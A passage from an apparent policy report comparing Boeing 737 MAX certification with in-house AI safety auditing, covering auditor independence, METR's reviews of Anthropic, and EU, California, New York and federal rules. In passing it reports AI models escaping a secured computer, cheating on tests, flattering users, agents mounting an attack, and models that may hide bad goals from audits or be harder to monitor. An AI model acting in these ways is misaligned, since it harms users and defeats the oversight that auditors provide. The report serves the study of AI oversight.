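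Wang's case is weaker evidence of pressure on auditors. She says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her involved an email account, not an audit or an outside evaluator. Still, she warned that colleagues would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outsiders could get them fired. They could conclude this even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees react to what they believe the reasons were. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

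US law now prohibits Boeing from stopping ODA unit members from contacting FAA staff. An authorized representative who lost a job over how they spoke to the FAA could at least argue that Boeing had interfered with a public function. Korbak was speaking to a private organisation his employer had invited. OpenAI decided whether to let METR in, what METR could examine, and which communications with it were acceptable. This control makes the pressure over outside contact stronger for AI auditors, whatever the reasons for the three dismissals.

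### No duty to report what no rule names

No rule required Boeing to report its test pilot's slow reaction, and its representatives had no specific duty to report their concerns. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including safety staff, described a similar gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in VentureBeat.

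The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who learned that a model could deceive its testers might have no violation to report. The signatories also objected to broad confidentiality agreements, which they said kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels failed.

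This was the position in 2024, before US states began passing laws on the most advanced models. The signatories had identified the same problem that the MAX investigators found, but it was much broader in AI. Aviation has detailed rules on evacuation, fuel systems and flight controls, so a representative can report many dangers as breaches, whereas most dangers in AI broke no rule.

Employees who use an internal channel can also face risks. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said OpenAI had warned him before his dismissal for sending the board a memo about security. Mowshowitz summarises this account in *OpenAI #8* and stresses that it is only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI had not publicly responded to it after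 more than a week. If the account is accurate, the warning would discourage other employees from raising concerns with the board.

Blumenthal raised the question of unreported incidents again in September 2026. He quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that the Hugging Face attack felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, while "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Outside researchers who studied the German website say OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' activity there by June and to have cut off their access. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to answer the employee's and researchers' claims. The claims suggest that the company could face the same choice Boeing did, between volunteering an inconvenient fact and staying silent because no rule covers it.

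### Changes after review

Boeing increased the power of MCAS more than fourfold without updating its safety assessment. AI developers change their products far more often. They may train a model further after testing it, connect it to new tools, or alter the instructions and software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

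Some changes to a model make it harder to audit. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Auditors and automated monitors often look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Blumenthal wrote that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, feared that technical changes in Astra would make abuse harder to detect and such investigations harder to repeat. An aircraft maker would create a similar problem by introducing a plane whose flight recorder stored less information. Evidence about earlier AI models might still be useful, but auditors would be less able to check whether it applied to the new one.

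Still, OpenAI told the public that the model had become harder to monitor, whereas Boeing did not give FAA engineers a full account of the new MCAS. AI companies can also repeat automated tests quickly and cheaply after a change, while Boeing would have needed new analysis, simulator sessions and perhaps flight tests. The danger is greater for AI because changes are so frequent, but AI companies have less excuse for not retesting.

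A fixed review date also works poorly for AI, because models can cause harm inside the company before release. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the usual check of a single model at its public release. An in-house auditor is well placed to keep checking between releases, as long as the company doesn't immediately move the auditor to the next launch.

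### Managers overruling experts

FAA managers overruled at least 13 technical experts over the MAX's rudder cables. Experts at most AI companies have a weaker formal position because they only advise. A senior manager who releases a model against their advice may be rejecting a recommendation rather than overruling a decision.

In one case in 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew the update within days. The company admitted that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had gone ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, a decision it said was wrong.

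The testers had only an impression to go on, while the evidence for release was quantitative. The FAA's specialists had a regulation, a panel's conclusion and a fatal accident to support them, but managers also overruled them. The cases suggest that clear rules help experts make their argument but don't ensure that managers accept it.

Companies sometimes respond to unwelcome advice, as Anthropic said it did after Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell how typical this is. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had rejected or failed to carry out any recommendations from its board's safety committee, and requested a list of them. Without such lists from several companies, outsiders can't know whether AI managers overrule their experts more often than managers at Boeing or the FAA did.

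### Where the comparison fails

No regulator has delegated any function to in-house AI auditors, so their duty as auditors is to their employer. They therefore don't face the divided loyalty at the centre of the Boeing case, but they also lack a protection that Boeing's unit members have. A Boeing supervisor who threatens a unit member to get a signature breaks a specific law, while an AI executive who asks an auditor to drop a test may only be giving an employee instructions.

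AI auditors also lack a settled standard. The evacuation test has a limit of 90 seconds, so a representative who approves a result of 95 seconds has plainly made a false finding. Nobody has agreed how much evidence an AI auditor needs to call the risk of hidden misalignment "low", so pressure is harder to detect. A slightly more favorable summary may be wrong without contradicting any test result, and its author may believe it.

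A standard would not prevent every failure, since the MAX complied with the rules as the FAA applied them. The lack of one also lets AI auditors study a new problem, such as models that recognize a likely test, without waiting for a regulator to write a rule about it. But an auditor who wants to stop a release needs more than freedom to investigate, because an objection based on the auditor's own concern is weaker than one based on a failed requirement.

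AI companies publish much more of their safety work than Boeing did. Boeing kept important assumptions about MCAS in internal documents that the FAA had not seen. Anyone can read a system card and criticise its reasoning, so an auditor who writes a careless argument risks embarrassment among other researchers. That risk may help offset pressure from managers.

Publication helps readers catch bad arguments, but it is poor protection against missing facts because the company still decides what to publish. Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 and complained that the company increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments, even when the assessors have access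 to confidential information.

Outsiders can also test AI models once a company has released them. Thousands of researchers can try to make a chatbot misbehave, whereas an independent engineer could not rent a 737 MAX for a few hours and feed it false sensor readings. In-house auditors know that others may soon find what they missed. This should encourage them to be thorough, and it gives them an argument against a manager who wants to hide a fault.

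The advantage is smaller for models that companies use only internally and for faults that appear only in rare circumstances. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an outside evaluator, examine their most capable internal model or models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. But the companies took part voluntarily in this pilot exercise, whereas anyone with an account can test a released model.

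### The case for auditing from inside

In-house auditors have the best access. They can follow a model through training, examine its internal activity, and ask colleagues why they made a recent change. METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to get a reasonably complete set of transcripts for an incident that lasted a few days. A permanent employee with the right permissions could have kept looking. The same argument from expertise supports delegation in aviation, and it is probably even stronger for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

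Many in-house auditors also took the job because they were worried about AI, which makes them unlikely to ignore a dangerous result just to please a manager. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Benton writes that many safety researchers he knows at AI companies want to do what is right for the world, and that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building.

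Good motives can still lead to compromise. According to Benton, these researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people might replace them if they left. The same worry could lead an auditor to accept a weak safety argument to keep some influence over the next one. People who can't bear such compromises may leave, as Benton and Leike did, which could make the remaining staff less independent on average even if no individual becomes less honest. Concern for safety helps, but Boeing's engineers presumably had it too, and it didn't prevent the mistakes over MCAS.

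Defenders can also point to the unfavourable results that companies publish. Anthropic described how Mythos Preview escaped from a secured computer, and OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. A company that wanted only flattering audits would have left these results out, so they are good evidence that in-house auditors can report bad news and that it can remain in the report after the company edits it.

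Bad news does not always stop a release. OpenAI released Astra with the monitoring problem, while Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking skills. An auditor may find it much harder to publish a fault that would delay a profitable product than one the company is willing to tolerate. The strongest evidence of independence would be a series of cases in which in-house findings delayed or stopped a release that executives wanted.

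A fair comparison should also account for the limits on outside auditors. The METR investigators had less time and less data than OpenAI's staff, and they worried about future access. An outsider with weak access may write a more independent report but miss more faults. In-house auditors are probably better placed to find faults, but it is harder to defend having them tell the public whether those faults are acceptable.

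### What a survey would need to ask

These cases are anecdotes and don't show how common such pressure is. In 2024 and 2026, OpenAI dismissed five researchers with ties to its safety work, but interpreting that number requires knowing how many people did similar work and why the company dismissed each researcher. Reporters also hear more from people who leave angrily than from those who have no complaint. A lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because an auditor who fears retaliation may say nothing.

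Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development. This suggests that many employees were willing to express concern publicly, but it doesn't show whether in-house auditors face pressure, because the signatories were self-selected and the petition did not cover interference with audits.

Boeing's own survey of its authorized representatives gives a better model. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company carried it out in 2016, and 39 per cent of those who responded perceived potential undue pressure. A survey of AI auditors would need at least one question with the same wording to allow a comparison. It should also ask about specific events in the past year, because people have different ideas of what counts as pressure:

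- Did anyone ask you to change a finding, or to leave a result out of a document for publication?
- Did you drop or shorten a test because of a release date, and did the published account mention it?
- Did a manager reject your advice on a release, and did you receive a written reason?
- Did you avoid contacting an outside evaluator because you feared the consequences?
- Did your pay, duties or access to models change after you reported a problem?

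A request to change a finding can be a proper correction, so the survey should let respondents say whether they agreed with it. Researchers should include contractors and people who left in the past year, since those who suffered most may have left. They should also survey the staff who build the models, because if developers reported as much pressure as auditors, the cause might be the company's general working conditions.

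Anonymity would be difficult because some audit teams are small enough for a manager to guess who gave an answer. An outside organisation could run the survey and combine results from several companies, though this would hide differences between them. It could also use a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth, and honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing certain about the individual. If *q* is the share of people who answer "yes" and *p* is the share for whom it is true, then

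*q* = ½ + ½*p*, so *p* = 2*q* − 1

If 60 of 100 people answered "yes", researchers would estimate that 20 per cent had experienced the pressure. But the coin adds noise, so the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, and the true figure could be almost zero or as high as Boeing's 39 per cent. With 400 respondents the margin would fall to about 10 points, enough to tell those two possibilities apart, but recruiting that many would probably require the cooperation of several companies.

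## Checks on in-house auditors: rules and proposals, 2023 to 2026

In-house AI auditors depend on their employer for pay, time, access to models and permission to speak to outsiders. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed or adopted several ways to reduce that dependence. They differ mainly in who else hears the auditors' findings: the company's board, an outside reviewer, a professional auditor or a government.

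### An internal audit function that reports to the board

The smallest change would take place entirely inside the company. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* for a team that checks whether the company's risk management works. Such a team, which corporate lawyers and accountants call "internal audit", is independent of senior managers and reports to the board of directors, typically through its audit committee. The in-house auditors who test models for deception are not internal auditors in this sense, and the team would check their work along with everyone else's.

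Under the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, the staff who make a product are ultimately responsible for its dangers, and specialists advise, monitor and challenge them. Internal audit tells the board how well both groups are doing and takes no part in their work. At an AI company, it could ask whether the alignment tests took place as the system card describes, whether the company cut them short to meet a launch date, and whether anyone answered the testers' objections. If a manager overruled an expert, the board would no longer have to rely on the manager alone for information about the dispute. Schuett also suggests that the internal audit team could receive reports from whistleblowers.

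Earlier studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But they concern ordinary business risks, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good internal auditors. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it only helps if the auditors can recognise bad practice.

Boeing's history supports the last two warnings. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and Boeing was listed there throughout the MAX programme. Its internal auditors evidently did not prevent the failure over MCAS. Internal auditors traditionally focus on finance and compliance, and one who knew little about flight controls would have had no reason to ask about a small addition to the trim system.

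*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices that would determine how useful an internal audit team is.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as release decisions and safety committees | Audits of models give the most direct evidence but cost a lot and go out of date fastest |
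| Sourcing | In-house; an internal head with outside specialists; fully outsourced | In-house staff keep secrets safer but raise more doubts about independence |
| Frequency | Annual; twice a year or quarterly; when a need arises; continuous | Frequent audits stay relevant but interrupt the developers' work |
| Access | Policies; procedures and internal reports; interviews and incident records; code, logs and test results | Technical access improves the audit but increases the risk of leaks |

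They see advantages in a mixed team under an internal head, because the company could then give its own staff more sensitive information than it gives outsiders. They also recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, which means an annual audit would cover about three past releases at once.

Governance audits look like the best value for countering the pressures seen at Boeing. They are cheap, stay valid longer than audits of models, and need little specialist knowledge. On the MAX, an auditor who knew nothing about aerodynamics could have compared a list of software revisions with a list of safety documents, noticed that no analysis covered any version of MCAS after Revision C, and asked why.

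An internal audit function would protect staff from individual managers more than from the company's commercial interests. Its head works for the company and may own shares in it, and the board may want to release a model as much as the chief executive does. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider such functions too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

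A company can also ask an outsider to criticise its argument that its models are safe. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without repeating all the tests. METR has done this for Anthropic several times since 2025, leaving a record of what such a reviewer sees, disputes and is allowed to publish.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, samples of test data and a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down its bad intentions, because such a penalty could have taught it to hide them.

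Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that an outsider with no formal power can correct an important premise. FAA engineers had no comparable exchange with Boeing about the four-second reaction time.

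METR also wanted to compare the checklist with the views of employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency, but this is weak evidence because an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to volunteer.

The next review covered Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate assessments of the original report and of a version that Anthropic had revised after receiving METR's comments. In the second assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the alignment audit. Anthropic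 had not analysed in depth how suspecting a test affected the model's behaviour. METR had also seen the model cheat in 19 runs of METR's tests, compared with five for the previous version, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

A smaller dispute shows how a published summary can conceal disagreement among staff. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

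The five may have misunderstood the question. But a company that checks only the answers that would complicate a release can't correct mistakes in the answers that support it. Following up with all 16, or having someone outside the company do the follow-up, would have avoided this problem.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence in the company's February report inadequate. The report's faults included counting a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

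METR's review of the sabotage report also used evidence from after the model's release. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Because both reviews relied on such evidence, they came too late to affect the release they concerned, though they could improve the next report.

A sceptic could also point out that METR criticised the reasoning in these reports but accepted their conclusions. One would expect this if the risks were low and Anthropic had argued the point badly, but a reviewer who wanted to keep a good relationship with the company might write the same thing. METR went slightly further in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they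 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold resembles a finding of compliance, but no public authority had to make that decision.

### More access, more redaction

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators who would work inside the company. On 15 October the company announced that METR's team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic gave them equipment and office space but kept the right to require redaction of certain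 sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had begun under the older terms, appeared five days after the announcement. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. METR then published a much better informed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

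| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal criticism, test samples, written answers, one interview | Publication review | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal criticism, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR made one minor point less revealing |
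| 20 October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor changes of wording after feedback |
| 5 November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

As its access grew, METR learned more that readers could not check, so they must now take more on trust, from METR instead of Anthropic. This can still be an improvement, because METR was free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A Boeing representative had no comparable way to tell the public that something was missing.

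Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

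The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer because Anthropic invited the evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. The criticism of METR's ties is weaker evidence against the reviews themselves, because METR has repeatedly published Anthropic's mistakes. But those ties matter more now that METR asks the public to accept conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

One way to reduce the dependence would be to let someone other than the managers choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not used this power and recommends that it do so next time.

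### Third-party audits and four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and repeat some of the company's tests, rather than only review the company's own argument. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, because a short visit can't justify as much confidence as years of supervision.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could find | What it would miss | Rough cost |
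|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal documents, interviews and samples of logs | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
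| 3: high | Years; full access to models and power to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

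They recommend level 1 as the minimum for the most advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. On the MAX, they would have learned about MCAS from the same incomplete documents as the FAA's engineers and would probably have missed the redesign. Level 2 auditors would also have interviewed staff from several departments, so they might have heard about the redesign from a test pilot, but only if flight controls were among the areas they sampled. Level 3 auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, which should have included the approval of the redesigned MCAS in March 2016, but someone would still have had to question how quickly pilots would react.

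### Does the MAX show that auditors must be outsiders?

In an appendix on other industries, Brundage and colleagues cite how much of the MAX's certification was delegated to Boeing, and an internal Boeing survey in which 29 per cent of its representatives feared the consequences of reporting safety concerns. They conclude that delegating certification to the company under examination creates dangerous conflicts of interest, and that AI auditors "must be genuinely independent third parties".

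The survey supports the first half of that conclusion, but the second half needs more evidence. It assumes that outsiders would have done better, and the investigations give several reasons to doubt this.

If the main failure was that information about MCAS did not reach the FAA, outside auditors could have had the same trouble. They would have known less about the aircraft than Boeing's engineers and depended on them for that information. Brundage and colleagues partly recognise this, since another of their lessons from the MAX is that nobody can oversee what they don't understand. But that lesson is a reason to use people who work on the product rather than outside auditors.

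The mistaken assumption about pilots would probably also have remained, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. In the dispute over the rudder cables, FAA managers sided with Boeing even though they didn't work for the company. An auditing firm that hoped for another contract might likewise side with the company it audits.

None of the inquiries recommended ending delegation. The 2020 Act kept Boeing's representatives inside the company and included measures intended to protect them.

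The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that an examiner who depends on the company needs a protected way to report to someone outside it who understands the work and can act on a warning. In aviation, the FAA was supposed to fill that role. AI has no equivalent authority, so third-party auditors may be the best substitute available. This is a good reason to want them, but it is based more on the state of AI regulation than on the MAX.

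Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI companies and could gain work from mandatory audits. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the contributors know better than most people how little access evaluators usually get.

### When the company pays its auditor

An outside auditor may still depend on the company for money. Brundage and colleagues warn of a return to the "rubber stamping" that they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Auditors who compete for contracts may favour the client without realising it. Making payment independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor can still worry about losing the next contract or future access.

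Accounting standards offer one partial remedy by limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from any one client, usually to 10 or 15 per cent. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist firm might not have enough clients even if it audited all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on other work.

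Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Other possible sources include a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, and business customers. There is little evidence about which works best. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between them, but they say that at level 3 the money must come from somewhere other than the audited company.

An audit firm with several clients has less to fear from any one of them than a Boeing representative has from Boeing. But an AI company can still decline to renew the firm's contract. Mandatory audits would help only if the company also could no longer pick a more agreeable auditor.

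### The EU's code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign the code are presumed to comply with the Act. Many had signed by January 2026, but Meta had not.

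Signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. There are so few evaluators now that this exception could become important. Under the code's eighth commitment, a company must also make someone responsible for assessing whether it manages the gravest risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could do this job, but under the code the company can choose who does it.

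The code also says that one sign of a healthy culture is that a company does not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish staff who give the authorities well-founded information about such risks. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An in-house auditor in Europe can therefore take a concern to a public authority, but still needs to connect it to the Act.

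### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

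The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

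SB 53's whistleblower section suits in-house auditors because it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and inform directors at least quarterly.

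This helps with the problem that current and former employees described in 2024, which was that most dangers in AI broke no rule. But a risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it involves killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor whose manager cuts a test from three weeks to one would find it hard to show such a danger. The ban on misleading statements may be more useful, because the auditor can report a possible breach of the law if the company then publishes a summary implying that the full test took place.

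The protection also depends on whom the employee tells, and the list of eligible recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, this section would not protect an employee merely because they spoke to an evaluator the company had invited.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It has similar publication duties but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law does not require a minimum of 50 victims, so it may cover some warnings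 that California's special rule does not.

### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In October 2026, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

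Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

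The reporting duty would improve on METR's position, because an evaluator could not keep such a finding private to please the company. But Brundage and colleagues consider the rule on payment insufficient. Registration without a licence would also do little to keep out incompetent or overly accommodating evaluators, and a company could seek out such an evaluator.

Under the bill described in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Aviation law instead puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that an aircraft complies before anyone may fly it. In March 2017 nobody could have proved in court that the MAX was about to kill 50 people, but it killed 346 within two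 years. A standard of imminent harm suits dangers that everyone can already see, and alignment audits rarely look for those.

In its defence, Anthropic says the draft contains sensible policies it had openly supported since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry" and reports that the company promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws. The scope of that passage matters to in-house auditors because their most specific protection in the United States is a state law.

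The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationally. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no other law prohibited the conduct. In aviation, a report about the Boeing test pilot's slow reaction time would have been a good example.

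### Evaluators who act for a government

No public proposal appears to copy the ODA programme by having a government authorise people inside an AI company to make findings on the government's behalf. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't authorise those outsiders to act for the government.

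The law could give government representatives inside AI companies the right to contact their agency and protection from interference. But a government can delegate only a task that it already has. The FAA can authorise Boeing's engineers to determine that an aircraft meets its standards because the law requires that determination before the aircraft enters service. For AI, legislators would first have to decide what a company must show before it releases a model or uses one internally.

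Six of the 12 aviation provisions in the following comparison have no counterpart in the AI laws described above. Most of these gaps exist because the aviation provisions were written for a system in which a public authority examines each product before release.

| What the 2020 aviation Act provides | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| The FAA approves each new member of a company's ODA unit | None for in-house auditors; Anthropic's draft bill would register outside evaluators |
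| Unit members may contact FAA staff directly, and those who make findings get an FAA adviser | California protects safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches to certain authorities, but gives them no adviser |
| Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work face personal penalties | None |
| Manufacturers may not punish employees for reporting safety violations | California's protection for safety staff; the EU directive for breaches of the AI Act |
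| Manufacturers must disclose automatic systems that affect safety | Published frameworks and risk summaries in California, with similar duties due in New York |
| Knowingly breaking the disclosure rules can cost $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York |
| Manufacturers must update the safety assessment after every significant change | California requires a new report when a company releases a substantially modified model |
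| The FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates critical findings | None; METR's checklist of assumptions was voluntary |
| Specialists advise on each new airliner type, and the FAA must answer them in writing | None; companies need not answer outside reviewers |
| FAA employees can appeal certification decisions and receive written reasons | None; there is no certification decision to appeal |
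| Congress authorised money for the FAA's technical staff | The UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; New York's planned office |
| An expert panel examines the independence and safety culture of companies with an ODA | None; in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture |
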